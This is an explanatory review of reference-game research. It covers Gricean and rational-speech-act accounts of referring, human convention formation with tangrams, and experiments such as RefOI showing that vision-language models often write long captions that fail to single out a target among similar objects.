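# Can multimodal language models describe an image so that a listener picks it out from others?

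## How reference games work and what human speakers do

A reference game has two players, a speaker and a listener. Both look at the same set of items, which may be photographs, patches of colour or objects in a single scene. Only the speaker knows which item is the target. The speaker describes it, and the listener tries to pick it out. Psychologists have used these games since the 1960s to study how people make themselves understood. Computer scientists now also use them to test vision-language models, which are language models that take images as well as text. The model describes an image, and researchers check whether a listener can identify it from the description.

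Unlike most tests of description, the game has a right answer. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* that researchers usually score image captions by how closely they match captions people wrote, although people differ a good deal in what they mention and how they word it. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" can be true and well written but useless to a listener choosing among four pictures of dogs on beaches.

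Some papers call the speaker and listener the director and matcher, and others call them the informant and guesser. The items other than the target are called distractors. A referring expression is a phrase used to pick out one particular thing for a listener.

### The task and its chance level

A reference game consists of a set of n items, a target t from that set, a message u and the listener's choice. *Towards Pragmatic Production Strategies for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (Giulianelli, 2022) describes the game in terms of probabilities. Before the message, the speaker gives the target a probability of 1, while the listener gives every item 1/n. The message shifts the listener's probabilities, and communication succeeds if the target ends up as the most probable item. The success rate is the share of trials in which the listener chooses the target.

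*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes the usual reference game as having n possible answers, so a listener who ignored the message and guessed would be right in one of every n trials on average. That is 50% of trials with two images and 8.33% with twelve, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of images. If listeners either recognise the target from the description or guess evenly among all the images, an 80% success rate means that they recognised the target in 60% of trials with two images and in about 78% with twelve.

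Two nearly identical photographs can be harder to tell apart than a dozen unrelated ones, so the difficulty depends on how similar the images are as well as how many there are. Fried and colleagues give the example of Colors in Context, a game in which players see three patches of colour. Even a phrase like "plain blue" can mean different things depending on the other two patches.

The items may also be objects within one image instead of separate images. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) describes a game of this kind that produced RefCOCO, a widely used collection of referring expressions. One player saw a photograph with an object outlined and wrote a phrase for it. The other saw the photograph and the phrase, and clicked on the object they thought it described. If the picture has three giraffes, "the spotted giraffe" fails because all of them are spotted, but "the giraffe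 with lowered head" works. The speaker can also use position ("giraffe on left"), which doesn't work when the items are separate images shown to each player in a different order. A variant of the game, RefCOCO+, banned location words to collect descriptions of appearance alone. Chance accuracy is harder to calculate in these games because the listener may click anywhere. The photographs contained an average of 3.9 objects of the target's kind, so a listener who understood only "giraffe" would be right very roughly a quarter of the time.

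The same paper compares descriptions written with and without a listener. Expressions from the game averaged 3.6 words. In a third collection, RefCOCOg, one group of workers wrote descriptions with no partner waiting and a second group checked them later. Those descriptions averaged 8.4 words. The photographs also differed between the collections, so the gap can't be attributed to the partner alone, but it fits the idea that people use fewer words when a listener is waiting.

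In a one-shot game, the players see each target once. In a repeated reference game, the same partners see the same items over several rounds, usually with feedback after each choice, so the speaker can learn which descriptions worked. Some versions let the listener reply, while others allow only one message. These differences strongly affect what we can conclude from a success rate.

### How much a speaker should say

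In work published in 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a few maxims and expect others to follow them. Dale and Reiter (1994) restated these maxims for reference in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*. In their version, a referring expression must be true of the target (Quality), give enough information to identify the target and no more (Quantity), mention only properties that help tell the target from the distractors (Relevance), and be short where possible (Manner).

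To identify the target, an expression must at least be what Dale and Reiter call a distinguishing description, meaning that every property in it is true of the target and each distractor lacks at least one of them. Suppose the target is a small black dog, and the distractors are a large white dog and a small black cat. "The black dog" is a distinguishing description because "black" rules out the white dog and "dog" rules out the cat. "The small dog" also works, but "the small black one" does not because it also fits the cat.

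They add a further condition, that the listener must know or easily perceive all this. They borrow an example of a speaker on a bus who tells a stranger to get off one stop before she does. The description is true and fits only one stop, but the stranger cannot use it without knowing where she will get off. The condition matters whenever the speaker's eyesight or vocabulary differs from the listener's. For example, asking for the magenta plug does not help a listener who cannot tell magenta from maroon.

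Saying too much can also confuse a listener. If a room has one table and someone says "sit by the brown wooden table", the listener may wonder why the colour and the wood matter. A speaker could avoid this by always using the shortest distinguishing description, but finding it is hard. A search that tries all one-property descriptions, then all two-property ones, and so on, has to check 175 candidates when the target has ten known properties and the answer needs three of them. With fifty properties and an answer of five, it has to check over two million. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that stays fast in every case.

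Dale and Reiter's incremental algorithm goes through a fixed list of attributes in order of preference, for example type, colour, size, instead of searching for the shortest description. At each attribute, it checks whether the target's value rules out any remaining distractors. If so, it adds the value to the description and removes those distractors. It stops when no distractors remain, and adds a noun if there is none yet. For the small black dog, it first adds "dog", which removes the cat, and then "black", which removes the white dog. No distractors remain, so the result is "the black dog" and the algorithm never checks size. If size had come first on the list, "small" would have removed the white dog and "dog" the cat, giving "the small dog".

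The algorithm never removes a word it has already chosen, so its descriptions can be longer than necessary, as people's can. In experiments that Dale and Reiter review, speakers who had to identify a white bird shown with a black cup and a white cup generally said "the white bird", though "the bird" would have been enough. The algorithm does the same when colour comes before type on its list: it chooses "white" to rule out the black cup, then "bird" to rule out the white cup, and keeps "white" even though "bird" alone would now be enough. Eye-tracking work gives this account some support, since speakers began to talk before they had finished looking over the distractors. Alternatively, speakers may mention colour because it helps a listener find the object faster, in which case the second half of Grice's maxim of Quantity is too strict. Dale and Reiter themselves warn against reading the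 maxims literally. A redundant adjective therefore does not by itself show that a model describes images badly.

### The rational speech acts model

The incremental algorithm gives one answer for each situation, while people vary. The rational speech acts model, which Giulianelli credits to Frank and Goodman (2012), gives each possible message a probability. It starts from an imaginary literal listener, L0, who takes a message at face value and divides belief evenly among all the items of which the message is true. L0(t|u) is the probability that this listener gives to the target t on hearing the message u. The speaker S then picks messages according to

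S(u|t) ∝ exp(α[log L0(t|u) − cost(u)])

Here cost(u) is the effort of the message, such as its length, and α sets how strongly the speaker favours better messages over worse ones. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each message's score by the sum of all the scores gives its probability.

Suppose the target is a blue circle, the distractors are a blue square and a green square, and the speaker may say one word. "Green" and "square" are false of the target, so the literal listener assigns it zero probability and both words score zero. "Circle" is true only of the target, so L0 is 1. "Blue" is true of two items, so L0 is 1/2. If every word has zero cost, the score is L0 raised to the power α. With α = 1, the scores are 1 and 1/2, so the speaker says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. With α = 4, the scores are 1 and 1/16, so the probability of "circle" rises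 to 16/17, or about 94%. If "circle" instead has a cost of log 2 and "blue" has zero cost, the two words are equally likely for any α.

A listener can apply the same reasoning in reverse. A speaker whose target was the blue square would say "blue" half the time and "square" half the time, since each word fits two items. A speaker whose target was the blue circle would say "blue" only a third of the time (with α = 1). A listener who reasons this way and hears "blue" gives the square a probability of 3/5 and the circle 2/5, although the word fits both equally well. This follows from Grice's maxim of Quantity, because a speaker who wanted the circle could have used the more informative word "circle". *Reasoning in Reference Games* tests this kind of reasoning in people, using games with three pictures and a fixed set of four messages. For instance, two of the messages are true of a green monster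 in a red hat, and a Gricean speaker chooses the more informative one.

Real speakers do not have access to what the listener believes, so, as Giulianelli notes, a realistic speaker must either carry a mental model of the listener or wait to see which item the listener picks. The basic model also doesn't explain why people strongly prefer "white bird" to "bird". Both phrases give L0 a value of 1, so they tie if the model has no penalty for extra words, and "bird" scores higher if it has one. Explaining the preference requires a further assumption, such as a listener who sometimes mistakes one thing for another and would benefit from a second cue.

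### From one description to an agreed name

All of this treats reference as something the speaker does alone. *Changing ideas about reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) traces that assumption to earlier psychology, particularly Olson's account. In that account, the speaker surveys the alternatives and chooses a description with just enough detail to distinguish the target from them. This makes referring a single step that ends when the speaker stops talking.

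Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that speakers and listeners establish a reference together. A speaker presents a noun phrase and the listener accepts it, by saying "okay" or by letting the talk continue. If the listener cannot accept it, the two of them repair it, add to it or replace it until they both accept it. To study this, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs needed items with no ready name, so they chose tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces. One person may see a dancer in the same figure that another sees as a bird.

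Eight pairs of Stanford students sat with an opaque screen between them, and each student had the same twelve tangram figures. The speaker's cards lay in a fixed order, and the listener had to put the other set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did this six times with the order reshuffled. Speakers used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One speaker first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, still mentioned the arms in the next two trials, and from the fourth trial on said only "the ice skater". At the start, 18% of placements took only a simple exchange in which the speaker named a figure and the listener said yes; by the fifth trial, 88% did. The error rate across all trials was 2%.

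An earlier experiment is evidence against the idea that players used fewer words simply because they got used to the figures. In Krauss and Weinheimer's work from the 1960s, people also shortened their descriptions, in one case from an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand to "martini", but only if their listeners could speak in return. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also looked at the order in which cards were placed. As the cards run out within a trial, there are fewer left to confuse, so each description should need fewer words than the last. Descriptions shortened by 4.6 words per position on the first trial, but by only 0.4 on the sixth. They infer that by then the pairs relied on names they had already agreed on and no longer needed to distinguish each figure from those left. The inference is reasonable, though the drop was smaller partly because an eight-word description has little room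 to shrink.

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, ran a much larger version of the experiment, pairing people online and letting them type to each other. After exclusions, they analysed 83 pairs, who went through the same twelve tangrams in six rounds. Each trial had one target, and both players saw after each choice whether it was right. In the first round, listeners chose wrongly in 20% of trials in which they had written something back and 23% of those in which they had stayed silent, a difference that was not significant. Human success on a first encounter was therefore about 77% to 80%, against a chance level of 8.33%. Most pairs were close to perfect by the last round. These figures exclude eight pairs who did badly in most rounds and seemed to be guessing or rushing.

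These first-round errors differ from the Stanford students' 2%, although both groups were people working with the same figures. The students spoke aloud, could continue until both were satisfied, and could use elimination towards the end of each arrangement. The online players typed and made one choice at a time from all twelve figures. A human baseline for tangrams therefore depends on the procedure, and a model's score is comparable only with the scores of people who played under the same rules.

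The online data also show that speakers shortened the description of a tangram more at its next appearance when the listener had chosen correctly than when the listener had been wrong. Descriptions of the next tangram in line showed no such effect, so speakers were responding to evidence about a specific description and not just relaxing after a success. Between the first round and the last, the number of articles and similar words fell by 91% and the number of nouns by 59%. Words from the same phrase tended to disappear together, as if speakers cut whole pieces of information once these had become redundant. Words that a speaker had at first used for only one tangram, such as "rabbit", were more likely to survive. Of the words in the final descriptions, 57% had already appeared in the first description of the same figure. The rest included near-synonyms and some late inventions, such as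 "portrait", which one pair arrived at only in the third round.

Each pair settled on a name for a figure, and the names differed between pairs. The success rate doesn't capture this, so researchers also measure the descriptions themselves. They count the words in a description, which matters here because vision-language models often write longer messages than people do. They also compute lexical overlap, the share of words in a description that the pair had used for the same item in the previous round. If "the guy leaning against the tree" becomes "the leaning guy", length falls from six words to three and the overlap is complete. If it becomes "the man by a trunk", only one word in five carries over. Lexical overlap treats "foot" and "leg" as unrelated, so some researchers instead compare numerical representations of the descriptions' meaning.

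Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, add a control that the older experiments lacked. Their 151 pairs played five rounds with ten tangrams, swapping roles after each round. Five of the figures were the target in every round, and the other five were each the target only once, at different points in the game. If practice or boredom explained the shorter messages, figures that first came up late in the game should have benefited too, but they benefited much less than the repeated figures in accuracy, brevity and speed. Descriptions of the repeated figures also grew more alike from round to round, even though the partners took turns writing them.

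### Common ground and the two senses of grounding

Such a pair has built up common ground, which is the knowledge that both partners have and know they share. An agreed way of describing an item within that common ground is called a conceptual pact, a term that goes back to work by Brennan and Clark in 1996. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) describes a pact as a shared way of conceiving of a thing, which the partners mark by using the same words for it. Some papers use the term "convention" instead.

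Speakers keep to the name agreed in a pact even after the distractors have changed and a simpler word would do, so a phrase that looks over-informative for the current set may be economical given the pair's history. A rational speech acts model that considers only the current items gives the speaker no reason to keep the name. Pacts are also specific to the partners who made them. Hawkins and colleagues cite several studies, including Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), for the finding that the short labels do not carry over to a new listener. Someone who hasn't heard a figure called "the ice skater" before may need a longer description that mentions its arms.

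It is less clear how much a pact contains beyond the label. Ji and colleagues had both partners describe, before and after the game, a separate set of tangrams that they never discussed together. The partners' descriptions were more alike after the game, which suggests that they had come to see the shapes more similarly. The increase in similarity was small, an estimated 0.03 on a scale where identical texts score 1, and the evidence that repeated play strengthened it was mixed.

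The word "grounding" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. In computer vision and language processing, it usually means tying words to what is seen. For example, a system grounds "the red cup" if it can find the red cup in the picture. In the study of conversation, it means establishing with a partner that one has been understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, give the example of Alan, who says "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet. Barbara must work out what he means, and each must be confident that the other takes the words that way, so Alan needs some sign from her.

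A program can have much of the first kind and very little of the second. Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, built a machine listener for the tangram descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues had collected. It sends the speaker's words to an image search engine, compares the resulting pictures with each of the twelve figures, and records which names now seem to belong to which figure. After a single message, its first choice was right 41.66% of the time, five times the chance level but far below the human listeners. Some of that accuracy may come from searches that returned the tangram itself, a risk Bingham discusses. But the program never replies, and the speakers had finished their games years earlier, so they could not learn that a name had worked.

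A one-shot reference game with no reply requires only visual grounding and some sense of what the listener can see and knows. Conversational grounding can develop in repeated games, but the usual measures detect it indirectly. Vocabulary overlap can rise because both partners adjust or because only one does. Brennan reports that people who talk or type to a computer system often adopt its terms, which would increase overlap even if the system did not adapt to theirs.

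## The view that models describe without identifying

One view is that vision-language models describe the target accurately, often at length, but that chance largely determines whether the description distinguishes it from the distractors. On this view, the models write a caption for an object when they should be identifying it.

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, the strongest being OpenAI's GPT-4o, with people as the listeners.

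### The RefOI experiment

Ma and colleagues made a new collection of images, RefOI, partly because models may already have seen the older ones. RefCOCO's photographs overlap with those in MSCOCO, a collection developers commonly use for training. RefOI has 1,485 photographs from a different source, each with one target object. The targets are 50 kinds of object, half of which MSCOCO also labels. For each kind, about ten photographs contain a single object of that kind and about twenty contain several. People described each target three times in writing and twice aloud, and were told to be precise enough for someone else to find it.

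Ma and colleagues gave most of the models the photograph with a red box around the target. In the default prompt, they asked for a description that would identify the object uniquely. In the brief prompt, they also asked the model to be as concise as possible while keeping the object identifiable. They wrote ten wordings of each prompt and picked one at random for each description, so the results don't depend on a single phrasing.

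The listeners saw the photograph without the box and read one description. They could click on the object they thought it described, report that several objects matched, or say they couldn't find it. Only a click on the target counted as a success. A listener who couldn't decide between two dogs could therefore report that both matched, rather than guess and be right half the time.

| Speaker and prompt | Success rate | Target alone of its kind | Others of its kind present | Words that did not help |
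|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 59.8% | 83.3% | 48.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, brief | 51.7% | 80.7% | 37.4% | 52.8% |
| XComposer, default | 52.2% | 81.7% | 37.6% | 92.8% |
| MiniCPM-V, default | 45.1% | 82.7% | 26.5% | 93.0% |
| LLaVA-7B, default | 39.5% | 81.5% | 18.6% | 87.3% |
| People, spoken | 92.2% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 9.2% |
| People, written | 89.3% | 91.3% | 88.3% | 7.3% |

GPT-4o did best of the eight models but still fell about 30 points short of people. The table omits two larger versions of LLaVA, which succeeded in 46.4% and 46.5% of trials under the default prompt. It also omits GLaMM and CogVLM-Grounding, whose developers trained them specifically to connect phrases with regions of an image. Under the default prompt, CogVLM-Grounding succeeded in 26.7% of trials and GLaMM in 3.8%, and in most of GLaMM's trials the listener could not find any matching object. Ma and colleagues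 suggest that such training improves a model's ability to connect words with images but does not necessarily teach it to make itself understood.

### Recognising an object and telling it apart

The second and third columns of figures are the best evidence for the view. If a photograph contains one dog, "the dog" is enough, so success mostly depends on recognising what is in the box. If it contains three, the speaker must also find something that is true only of the target. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 83% in the first case to 48% in the second, while people's fell by two or three points.

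This is even clearer in the other models. LLaVA-7B, a small open model, came within two points of GPT-4o when the target was the only object of its kind in the photograph, but was 30 points behind when there were others. The difference in their overall scores therefore comes almost entirely from the harder photographs.

GPT-4o's errors count against another possible explanation, that the model has trouble seeing the target. Photographs with several objects of one kind may be more crowded, and their targets smaller. People's steady results show that the targets were visible enough to describe, but these conditions might make seeing harder for a model than for a person. A speaker who misperceives the target should mostly send listeners to the wrong object or to none. With GPT-4o under the default prompt, listeners clicked on the wrong thing in 12.0% of trials and found no match in 4.2%, but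 reported several matches in 24.0%, so most of its failed descriptions fitted the target and something else as well. With people's spoken descriptions, listeners reported several matches in only 0.7% of trials.

Recognition plays some part. GPT-4o succeeded with 63.3% of objects of the kinds that MSCOCO labels and 56.3% of other objects, which suggests that familiarity helps. But this seven-point difference is smaller than the 35-point difference between targets with and without similar objects present. Even when no similar objects were present, GPT-4o scored about eight to ten points below people.

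GPT-4o's overall score of 59.8% depends on the mix of photographs in RefOI, so it is not a general measure of how well the model refers to things. About two-thirds of the photographs contain several objects of the target's kind. The model scored 48.1% on those and 83.3% on the rest, and the weighted average is roughly the reported figure. If nine in ten targets had been the only object of their kind, the same model would have scored about 80%.

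### Which words speakers choose

Ma and colleagues also asked annotators to mark which words in the successful descriptions had helped to locate the target. In GPT-4o's default descriptions, 90% of the words had not helped, compared with 7% to 9% in people's descriptions. Some of the models' surplus comes from stock openings. Several of the published examples begin with phrases like "the object in the red box is", which are useless to a listener who sees no box. But these openings account for only a few words in descriptions that often run to several sentences.

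When the prompt asked for brevity, GPT-4o's share of unhelpful words fell to 53%, but reports of several matches rose from 24.0% to 31.5% of trials. Its success rate also fell by eight points, so it must have cut some words that listeners needed. People's expressions were shorter than the models' brief ones and succeeded about 90% of the time, so short expressions need not be less accurate. The same prompt hardly changed the success rate of XComposer, the best of the open models, but 80% of its words were still unhelpful.

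People relied heavily on position, as in "the fire truck farthest from the camera", whereas models more often listed visual features such as colour and texture. This difference matters most when the distractors resemble the target, because two identical cups on a table may differ only in position.

Photographs vary in too many ways at once to show why a speaker prefers one property to another, so Ma and colleagues drew 625 simple images, each with two grey shapes. The target, marked with an arrow, was always the same small, light square. The other shape varied in size (from equal to the target to twice as large), shade, roundness of its corners, and direction from the target. Each of these four properties had five settings, and the images covered every combination. Depending on the settings, a speaker could identify the target as the smaller one, the lighter one, the square one or the left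 one.

Participants chose the most intuitive of these four expressions, and each image received three answers. The researchers tested three sizes of LLaVA by measuring the probability that each model assigned to "smaller", "lighter", "left" and "square" as the next word, rather than having it write a description.

The larger the second shape was, the more often people said "smaller", and the same held for the other three properties. They slightly preferred "left" to "smaller" when both would work, which agrees with older findings that people mention location even when they don't need to. LLaVA's probabilities changed much less as the differences grew, and the models often favoured one visual property regardless of how noticeable it was.

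A fixed order of preference, like the one in Dale and Reiter's incremental algorithm, would produce a similarly flat response, and that algorithm does identify its targets. The test therefore shows that LLaVA chooses words differently from people, but it doesn't show that those choices would fail. A listener can also find the square if the speaker mentions a small difference in shade, though it may take longer. The evidence is also limited because the test used only three answers per image, offered four options instead of asking for a composed description, and left out GPT-4o.

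### Why text metrics miss ambiguity

Human listeners cost money, so researchers often score descriptions automatically. Some metrics count the words a description shares with human-written ones. BLEU-1, for example, is roughly the share of a description's words that also occur in a human version, with a penalty for very short descriptions. METEOR is similar but matches words more flexibly. Other metrics use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. BERTScore compares the embeddings of two texts, and CLIPScore compares those of a text and an image.

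One of the RefOI photographs shows how all of these metrics can miss a description's failure to identify its target. The target is a chocolate cookie with others near it. People called it "the largest cookie" or "the chocolate cookie in the front". GPT-4o described a single chocolate cookie with a crackled surface, lying on black and white checkered fabric. Listeners reported several matches. The description still scored 26.4 on METEOR, well above GPT-4o's average under either prompt (17.4 and 19.0). Its BLEU-1, BERTScore and CLIPScore results were between the model's averages for the two prompts.

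This is because overlap metrics give credit for words whether or not they distinguish the target. "The chocolate cookie" uses only words from the reference "the chocolate cookie in the front", but it omits "in the front", the only part that identifies the cookie. "The nearest one" shares only "the" with that reference, yet it would identify the cookie. BERTScore has a similar weakness, since "largest cookie" and "cookie" are close in meaning even though "largest" is the word that identifies the target. CLIPScore measures how well a text fits an image, and a description that fits the target can fit its neighbours equally well.

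Over the whole collection, some metrics rank speakers in the wrong order. On CIDEr, an overlap metric that gives more weight to rarer words, CogVLM-Grounding scored 41.6 under the default prompt and GPT-4o scored 0.03, although listeners found GPT-4o's targets more than twice as often. CLIPScore gave GPT-4o's default descriptions 80.8 and people's about 71. The overlap metrics did score people's spoken descriptions well above every model's, but they were comparing those descriptions with other people's, which would share vocabulary and style whether or not they helped a listener find the target. Using a model as the listener did not expose the ambiguity in the cookie example either. CogVLM-Grounding located the right cookie from GPT-4o's ambiguous description, perhaps because it chose the most prominent one.

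In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) show that an embedding metric becomes more useful when it compares the target with alternatives. They computed CLIPScore between each description and 5,000 photographs, including the one it described, and recorded where that photograph ranked. Descriptions that combined the details from five human captions gave it an average rank of 12. Adding words without adding information did not make a description more specific. Wordy paraphrases of a single caption gave the photograph an average rank of 34, slightly worse than the original caption's 27.

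Kapur and colleagues also found that asking GPT-4o-mini to be concise slightly improved the ranking, whereas Ma and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o for brevity made it less successful. These results are compatible because the tests used different kinds of alternatives. The ranking test used assorted photographs of different things, so a short list of the main contents helps a lot in telling them apart. In most RefOI photographs, the alternatives include objects of the same kind in the same scene. CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, also handles spatial relations poorly, as Kapur and colleagues acknowledge. Phrases like "in the front", which RefOI's listeners often needed, may therefore do little to improve the ranking.

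### Two viewpoints on the same room

Earlier evidence comes from a task in which naming the object does not help. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) placed three identical balls in realistic 3D indoor scenes and gave the speaker and the listener different viewpoints. The speaker saw the target in blue and the other two balls in red, while the listener saw all three in red. The speaker had to describe the target's location in a way that made sense from the listener's viewpoint.

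Over 1,485 scenes, pairs of people succeeded 87.6% of the time. With human listeners, GPT-4o succeeded in 64.9% of scenes and LLaVA-1.5 in 55.7%. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. If listeners either understood the description or guessed at random, they understood people in about 81% of scenes, GPT-4o in 47% and LLaVA-1.5 in 34%, so the gap between people and models is wider than in the raw rates.

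A program trained to make a pair of GPT-4o players fail chose the positions of the balls in half of the scenes. This did not widen the gap between people and GPT-4o, which was just as large in the other half, where the positions were random (90.2% against 67.8%).

The models' wording differed from people's in much the same way as in RefOI. People often described the ball from their own viewpoint or the listener's, as in "closest to me" or "on your left". The models rarely used the listener's viewpoint and mostly located the ball by its position among other objects. Their descriptions were also much longer. In a subset of the scenes, GPT-4o's averaged 79 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 16 for people's.

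This supports the view less directly than RefOI does, because some errors could come from poor spatial reasoning. A speaker might understand that the description must single out one ball and still confuse left and right when imagining the room from the other side. But ambiguity was part of the problem too, since the researchers examined a sample of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions by hand and judged 43.6% to be genuinely ambiguous.

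### Other conditions and newer models

In both experiments the speaker sends one message and gets no reply, so the results do not show whether a model would correct itself after a listener chose wrongly or asked a question. This restriction cannot explain the gap, because the human speakers worked under it too. The models' age is a more serious limitation. By the end of 2026, GPT-4o was more than two years old and LLaVA-1.5 more than three.

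Wright and Suhr (2026) ran a newer one-shot test with human listeners in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, though the model they started from, Molmo-7B, dates from 2024. They used 200 examples from each of four sets, two of which came from RefOI. Three listeners heard each expression in a synthetic voice and clicked on the image. An expression counted as a success if at least two of them clicked on the target.

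Before any further training, Molmo's expressions succeeded for 88.3% of the RefOI targets that were the only object of their kind and 62.8% of those that appeared with others of the same kind. People's expressions succeeded for 93.5% and 84.8%, respectively. The gap was therefore about five points in the easy case and 22 in the hard one. Ma and colleagues had found the same pattern with other models and a different procedure.

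Molmo's 62.8% and GPT-4o's 48.1% on the same kind of photograph are not comparable, because Wright and Suhr's listeners had no way to report several matches, so an ambiguous expression could succeed through a lucky guess. If the listeners in the earlier experiment who reported several matches had instead guessed between two objects, GPT-4o's overall rate under the default prompt would have risen from 59.8% to about 72%. Forcing listeners to choose therefore hides some of the ambiguity that this view is about.

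The new test also measures how much time extra words take. Over all four sets, Molmo's expressions averaged 15.4 words and people's averaged 3.4. Listeners took an average of 8.2 seconds from the start of the speech to click on Molmo's targets and 3.9 seconds for people's. For a bowl that a person called "bowl on bottom left", Molmo described the colour of the bowl, its border and the sauce inside before giving the location. This verbosity is not fixed, since Molmo produced much shorter expressions after Wright and Suhr trained it.

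There is some evidence that the captioning habit persists in models from 2025 and 2026, though little of it comes from human listeners. *Communicating about Space* (2026) examined 150 failures by Gemini-3-Pro-thinking, the best model in its tests, in dialogues between partners who saw a scene from different viewpoints. Some failures involved a description that fitted more than one object in the partner's view, especially in cluttered scenes. Because the sample contains only failures, it shows that the problem still occurs but not how often.

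*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) describes a task in which several models each see part of a scene and send short messages to a model listener that sees nothing. Without training for the task, the speakers tended to caption their own view regardless of what the listener needed to know. Even so, the strongest model did as well from messages as it did when shown all the views, and most of the others came within four points of their scores with all the views. A caption can give the listener the fact it needs without having been written to do so, particularly if the listener is a model that can pick out what is relevant.

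In the game Dixit, a storyteller gives a clue to a picture card and scores only if some of the other players, but not all, pick it out from the cards on the table. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, on this task. Their clues were generally too specific. For a card on which one person's clue was "Let it go", after the song from *Frozen*, GLM-4.6V wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak", which fitted only that card. The descriptions in RefOI had the opposite fault of fitting too many things, but in both cases the model described what was in the picture when the task required something else. The comparison is limited because a Dixit storyteller sees only its own card and cannot adjust the clue to the others.

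The strongest evidence against the view, at least as a claim about current models, concerns GPT-5.2. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 described items to human listeners. In the first round, before the partners had any shared history, GPT-5.2 reached about 85% accuracy, and pairs of people reached about 80% with the study's photographs of baskets. The listener chose from 18 baskets, so chance was under 6%, and every distractor was the same kind of object as the target. GPT-4o did badly under these conditions in RefOI.

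The task was not strictly one-shot, because players in the original human version typed to each other and could revise earlier choices, so a listener could recover from a poor description. It also suited a speaker that lists visual features. Baskets in separate photographs have no useful position to mention, and a thorough description of the weave, handle and colour may well include whatever sets one basket apart. GPT-5.2 could have succeeded by working out how each basket differed from the rest, or by describing each one so fully that the description included the difference anyway. Both strategies would produce the same success rate, so only a test that changes the distractors while keeping the target could distinguish them.

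## The view that models can refer well once training rewards it

A second view is that vision-language models often write long or ambiguous descriptions because of their training rather than a lack of ability. On this view, a model can usually detect what distinguishes the target and describe it, but its training hasn't rewarded it for doing so.

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) points out that human speakers shorten their expressions to save effort while still being understood, and that models are aware of neither consideration. A model loses nothing by writing a long message. Preference training, in which a model learns to give the kind of answer that raters prefer, can make the problem worse. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies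 that found such training makes answers longer.

Ambiguity could have a similar cause. Someone captioning a single photograph has no distractors to rule out, so captions give a model few examples of a detail chosen because the neighbouring object lacks it. In the rational speech acts model, a message's score depends on how likely the listener is to pick the target and how much effort the message takes, but ordinary caption training includes neither factor.

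Rewarding a model for success and brevity would test this explanation. If incentives are the problem, the model should improve quickly without learning much that is new. If it cannot see or express the difference between two objects, the reward should help little.

### Choosing among a model's own captions

The idea predates today's vision-language models. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, built a speaker for a game with two cartoon scenes, one of them the target. They trained it on about 10,000 scenes with up to six captions each, and each caption was written for a single scene on its own.

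They trained two small neural networks on these captions. The first, the literal speaker, generates a caption for one scene without using the other. The second, the literal listener, takes a caption and estimates which of two scenes it describes. To describe a target, the system draws 100 captions from the literal speaker, scores each one with the literal listener, and keeps the best. In one example, the target shows an owl in a hat, sitting in a tree. A caption about the hat would be true, but "the owl is sitting in the tree" is better because the other scene has no tree.

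A system that relied on the listener network alone might choose an odd sentence that happened to trigger the right response. Andreas and Klein therefore scored each caption u for a target t as

S0(u|t)^λ × L0(t|u)^(1−λ)

where S0 is the probability that the literal speaker writes the caption, L0 is the probability that the literal listener picks the target, and λ sets the balance between them. They used λ = 0.02, which gives the listener almost all the weight. Suppose the speaker writes one caption with probability one in a thousand and the listener is undecided about it (0.5), while a second caption has a probability of one in a million and the listener is 95% sure. The scores are about 0.44 and 0.72, so the rarer caption wins. With λ = 0.5 the first caption would win easily. Even the small weight of 0.02 was enough to keep the sentences natural, since human raters gave them 4.8 out of 5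 for fluency, the same as the literal speaker's own captions.

With people as listeners, this system succeeded in 81% of trials. The literal speaker alone succeeded in 64%, and an earlier method that took the distractor into account during training succeeded in 69%. Guessing would succeed in 50%. Assuming listeners guessed whenever they didn't recognise the target, they recognised it in 62% of trials with the full system and 28% with the literal speaker. For pairs of scenes that differed in a single object, the full system succeeded in 68% of trials and the literal speaker in 53%.

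The literal speaker never changed, so it must already have been able to write the useful captions but lacked a way to choose them. In development tests, success rose with the number of captions, from 66% with one to 75% with ten and 83% with a hundred, but only to 85% with a thousand.

However, only the listener network took the distractor into account. Andreas and Klein also trained a new speaker to imitate the chosen captions, so that it would no longer need a listener. It succeeded in 69% of trials, hardly better than the literal speaker's 66% on the same scenes. They suggest that the new speaker's network may have been too simple, or that the randomly paired scenes in its training may have been too easy to tell apart.

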